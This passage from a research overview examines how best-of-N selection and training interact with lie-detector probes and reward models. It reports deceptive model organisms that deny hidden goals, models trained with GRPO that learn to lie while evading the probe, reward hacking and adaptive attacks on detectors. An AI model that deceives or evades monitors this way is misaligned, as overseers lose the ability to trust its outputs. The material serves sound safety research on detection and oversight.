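*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) is mainly about training models against a lie detector, but it also compares a detector's scores for different responses to one prompt. The scores depended heavily on whether the response was true, but a false response written by hand fooled the detector. This was a single example, chosen as an illustration.

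### Occasional lies

Without a direct test, we can only estimate what these detectors might achieve. Suppose a model lies on 20% of its attempts at every prompt, and a selector returns whichever of two candidates the detector scores as less suspicious. If each detector's AUROC also holds between answers to the same prompt, the two-candidate formula from the second section gives the following results.

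| Score | AUROC | Lies among returned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Apollo instructions, MASK questions | 0.374 | 24.0% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 20.0% |
| Unrelated Questions, trained lies | 0.62 | 16.2% |
| Apollo or Did-You-Lie probe, trained lies | 0.75 | 12.0% |
| Axial probe, hidden goals | 0.908 | 6.9% |
| *AgentDecept* probe, false claims | 0.979 | 4.7% |
| Perfect detector | 1 | 4.0% |

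A lie detector with a high AUROC pooled across many questions may still fail to pick out the deceptive answers to a single question, because pooled AUROCs often overstate how well a score ranks answers to the same question. The overstatement might be smaller for lie detectors, since a lie and an honest answer to one question can differ more than two honest attempts do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

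Detection rates at a 1% false positive rate are a poor guide to selection. They measure the share of lies that look more suspicious than 99% of honest outputs, whereas a selector fails when a lie looks less suspicious than every honest candidate in the same pool. For example, as a filter that catches 18.9% of lies, the *AgentDecept* probe would reduce their share from 20% to about 17% at best. Used to select between two candidates, it could reduce that share to 4.7%. For larger pools, a developer should check whether any lies score as low as the least suspicious honest outputs.

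Some evidence suggests that models, at least under pressure, lie in only some of their responses to a given prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* includes a stricter measure that counts a model as lying on a prompt if any of ten runs contains a lie. All the tested models did significantly worse on this measure than on a single run. If each prompt had produced either all lies or none, the extra runs would have made no difference. Many pools of sampled outputs should therefore contain an honest answer for a selector to find.

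### Consistent lies

If the model instead always lies on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest, every row of the table becomes 20%, because a selector cannot choose an honest output when every candidate is a lie.

This is probably the more dangerous case. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model pursuing a harmful goal over many interactions without getting caught may have to be aware of that goal in many contexts. Such a model would have a reason to deny the goal every time someone asked about it. The model organisms described above are meant to reproduce this, since they are trained to deny their hidden behaviour whenever they are asked about it.

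Selection can make consistent lies harder to catch, much as resampling after a rejection does, because it favours the lies that the probe is worst at recognising. When the Bird Labs organism talks to enterprise customers, 6% of its false denials escape the probe. If the system draws eight false denials, picks the least suspicious and only then checks it against the threshold, a lie escapes whenever any of the eight scores below the threshold, which could happen up to 39% of the time (1 − 0.94^8).

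A system can avoid this by running the alarm on the whole pool before selecting anything. It could refuse or escalate when the candidates' average suspicion score is high, or when most of them exceed the threshold. Eight suspicious answers to one prompt are also better evidence of a problem than one, provided the probe isn't just reacting to the topic. To check for that, a developer can ask a similar question that the model has no reason to lie about, as Cooney and colleagues did when they asked about the user's age as well as the user's gender.

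## What happens when something pushes against the signal

Selecting the least suspicious of several lies is one example of pressure on a score, which can make the score less reliable in use than it was in testing. Pressure can come from three sources:

- **The selector's own search.** The more candidates a system compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is wrong.
- **A hostile user**, who looks for prompts that lead to harmful outputs with good scores.
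- **Training**, which makes a model more likely to write whatever scores well.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-N changes which outputs users see, even though the model stays the same. Researchers usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model writes output y with probability P(y) in one try, and selection returns it with probability Q(y), then

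KL = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / P(y))

This is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N it has an upper limit:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 8 and 3.2 nats at N = 64. Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the model almost never writes the same output twice, as with long answers, but it can be far too high for short ones. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

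The bound limits how much the outputs change, but it is the same for a good score and a bad one, so it can't be used to tell whether they improve. A simpler and often more useful limit is that selection can't make any output more than N times as likely as before, because it can only return an output from the pool of N samples.

### One sample in a hundred

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation, the harm from maximising a flawed score too hard, to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value, and similarly the highest-scoring of many outputs is often one whose score is too high.

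Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are bad. Most of them score below every good output, but 1% of all outputs are bad and get top scores. The score's within-question AUROC is then 0.95, which looks excellent. A selector returns a bad output if the pool holds at least one of these misjudged samples, or if every candidate is bad:

P(returned output is bad) = 1 − 0.99^N + 0.19^N

| Candidates | Pool holds a misjudged sample | Bad outputs returned |
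|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 23 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 47.4% |

The selector works best when it chooses among three candidates. With 23 or more, it does worse than a random pick. A developer could easily miss the problem in testing, because 300 labelled outputs would include only about three misjudged ones.

Perplexity's preference for some responses that never reach an answer is a weakness of this kind.

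### When larger pools hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how much quality best-of-N loses compared with an ideal way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, it is

loss ≤ C/N + √(N · ε²)

Here ε² is the score's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, and C measures how rare good outputs are. If the model gives a good output with probability q, and the ideal is to return only good ones, C is 1/q. As the pool grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good output, but the second term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an output that the score misjudges.

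The two terms balance when N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). In the example above, C is 1.25 and ε is 0.1, which gives an N of about 5, close to the true optimum of 3. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to √N.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in how true quality changes as optimisation against a flawed score gets stronger. Quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

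Huang and colleagues used reward models to choose among 8,192 answers to GSM8K problems from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Choosing with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, while choosing with a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1%.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pools of up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with the largest pool. On reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

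### Softer selection and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before quality falls. A builder with labelled pools can use the V-STaR formula from the second section to calculate accuracy at every smaller pool size, then choose the most accurate size. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, can tune either the pool size or the randomness of softmax sampling. It also needs a one-time sample of outputs whose scores and true quality are both known.

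One test of tuned softmax sampling used 60,000 sampled responses to one summarisation prompt, with scores made misleading only for the top 5%. With more than about 50 candidates, the method achieved roughly 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preference labels from a larger one, which also measured true quality. Tuning again avoided the decline in true quality. When a score consistently disagreed with true quality, the best setting was to pick at random.

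Khalaf and colleagues also propose setting the pool size at random, by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution and adding one. In theory, this comes very close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence.

Huang and colleagues instead limit how much selection can favour any one output. Their method gives each candidate a weight based on its score s:

weight = max(0, (s − λ)/β)

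The method sets λ so that the weights average 1 and returns a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. The builder chooses β, which limits the largest possible weight however many candidates there are. If that limit is 5, the 1% of misjudged outputs in the example can make up at most about 5% of what users see.

With the small reward model on GSM8K, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, it did no better than best-of-N (12.4% against 13.1%). Many of the other differences were also within the margin of error, so the method mainly protects against bad scores.

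Yu and colleagues lower the scores a reward model gives to unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical responses, and use its prediction error to measure how unusual a new response is. Subtracting a multiple of this error from the reward raised accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. Ignoring the reward and returning the most typical response did almost as well, at 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, typicality alone scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% when combined with the reward. Much of the benefit therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model.

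None of these experiments used a white-box score from the generating model. Yu and colleagues came closest, but they read the reward model's hidden states.

Probes on the generating model mostly seem to plateau as the number of samples grows. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the answer with the highest probe score was correct on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions with both 16 and 32 samples, while oracle accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. HSRM gained at most 1.2 points when its pool grew from 8 to 64. The Q-Probe trained with cross-entropy got slightly worse as its pool grew to 48. Most tests of white-box selectors stop at 64 candidates, far fewer than the largest pools in the reward-model experiments, so they can't rule out a later decline.

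### Hostile users

Attacks can defeat activation-based detectors, including some that do very well on ordinary inputs.

A selector can worsen an attack's effect. If a hostile prompt raises the share of misjudged outputs from 1% to 10%, a pool of eight contains at least one misjudged output 57% of the time. As with lies, checking the whole pool before selecting and using fewer candidates for suspicious prompts both reduce this risk.

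A second detector, like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, helps only when it catches harmful outputs that the first one misses. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of harmful outputs. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same outputs. Developers therefore have to measure how often both detectors miss the same output under attack.

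A fair test lets attackers know about the defence and adapt to it, because results on a fixed set of old attacks show only how well the defence stops those attacks. The Gemini probes fell short when attackers could adapt.

If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, though this limit doesn't cover new kinds of attack. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million similar attacks.

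Evaluators also need to report how many harmless requests the defence rejects at the same threshold, since a filter that rejects every request would stop every attack. They also need a judge of harm that is separate from the probe. If they use the probe's score to decide whether an attack succeeded, they will miss the attacks that evaded the probe.

### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to avoid detection. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has a system prompt with several facts, followed by a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive reply that contradicts the facts. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer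 asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.
2. They used the probe to help label the other conversations. In this simulation, a cheap labeller usually prefers a lie that the probe misses, while an expensive labeller reviews replies that the probe flags and usually prefers the truth.
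3. They trained the model on these preferences.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's replies were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The simulated labellers gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring the lie was

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. A model could therefore earn the most by lying without detection.

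Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score highest under a reward model trained on the labelled preferences.

| Training | Lies detected during labelling | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
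| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome depended on the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, the trained models were mostly honest. When it caught less than about 70%, they lied in reply to most questions, and the detector used in training almost never flagged those lies. The probe caught about 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but catching more than 99% required a false positive rate above 10%.

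The training method mattered because GRPO lets the model try different replies and learn which ones earn a high reward. DPO shows it only one fixed pair of replies per question, so it has little chance to learn how to avoid the probe. At realistic detection rates, DPO models lied less than 25% of the time.

**The KL penalty** reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point:

reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

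With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero. When the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every reply followed one template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less, probably because the labelled data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

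Cundy and Gleave, like Prasad and colleagues in *Features as Rewards*, ran the probe on the original model's activations rather than the trained model's. Training therefore can't defeat the probe by changing the model's activations, but it can still lead to wording that the probe misjudges.

Many of the undetected lies scored just below the threshold, still well above honest replies. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. A selector might still rank honest replies above many of these lies, but the model that lied 93% of the time would rarely produce an honest reply for it to choose.

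For developers who train with a detector, Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty, a method such as DPO that limits exploration, and a second monitor that is not used in training. Their results come from one dataset, in which the detector's training data closely matched the data it later labelled.

### Larger models and mismatched data

FAR.AI repeated the experiment on Llama and Qwen models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained the models with an algorithm similar to GRPO. They adjusted the penalty automatically to keep each model's KL divergence near 0.15, so that differences in how far training moved each model would not distort the comparison.

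With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if its score was below 0.999, so a more sensitive threshold might catch some of these. Larger reward models can learn the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately, and at lower detection rates they did. But larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which more than made up for this.

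Removing the expensive labeller made little difference. In the version without it, every reply the detector flagged automatically got a negative reward. Both versions ended with about 10% to 20% undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

The method worked much worse when the detector's training data came from somewhere else. The table shows how many honest replies each detector flagged when set to catch 90% of lies, according to FAR.AI's summary of the study.

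| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | – |

A detector trained on text from other models also did badly on replies written by the model being trained. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies when set to a high detection rate. Training the detector on the model's own replies reduced the problem.

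These experiments used the detector only to label data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which putting a deception probe's score directly into the reward led models to hide their deception from the probe, although a strong enough KL penalty or probe penalty prevented this. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only lies that are evident from the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could also catch them.

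### When selected outputs become training data

Selecting among outputs doesn't change the model's weights, so an output that gets a mistakenly high score in one call is no more likely to be sampled in later calls. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-N can still exploit a score's errors in a single call, but those errors don't build up in the model.

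They can build up if a developer trains the model on the selected outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers did this and that later research has trained models to imitate best-of-N.

Suppose training reproduces the selected outputs perfectly and the score stays fixed. In the earlier example, best-of-8 raises the share of misjudged outputs from 1% to 7.7%. After training on the selected outputs, 7.7% of the model's single samples are misjudged. Selecting from eight again raises the share to 47%, and a third round to 99%. Two rounds have the same effect as best-of-64, and three the same as best-of-512.

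Pressure on the signal can be unintentional. If a service shows users only selected answers and later trains on their ratings, the selector has already shaped the training data. A developer can check for problems by labeling fresh samples from the new model before each training round, and stop if the selector's scores are rising but true quality is not.

Training a model directly on a confidence score has similar risks. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that maximising self-certainty raised accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed. Training stayed stable when self-certainty only determined how strongly to reinforce each sampled answer. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), credits this stability to computing self-certainty from the current model instead of a frozen copy.

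Results on code are less encouraging. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on certainty scores shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 in 90 steps. Self-certainty rose and the text became more repetitive, but the models did not get better at solving problems. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes using self-certainty only for some comparisons between answers to make the gains last longer.

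Rewarding agreement can also remove the variety that selection depends on. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training rewards whichever sampled answer is most common, the model eventually always gives the answer it originally favoured, even if that answer is wrong. A model that most often gives 8 for the fence puzzle would learn to give 8 every time, and no selector could then return 9.
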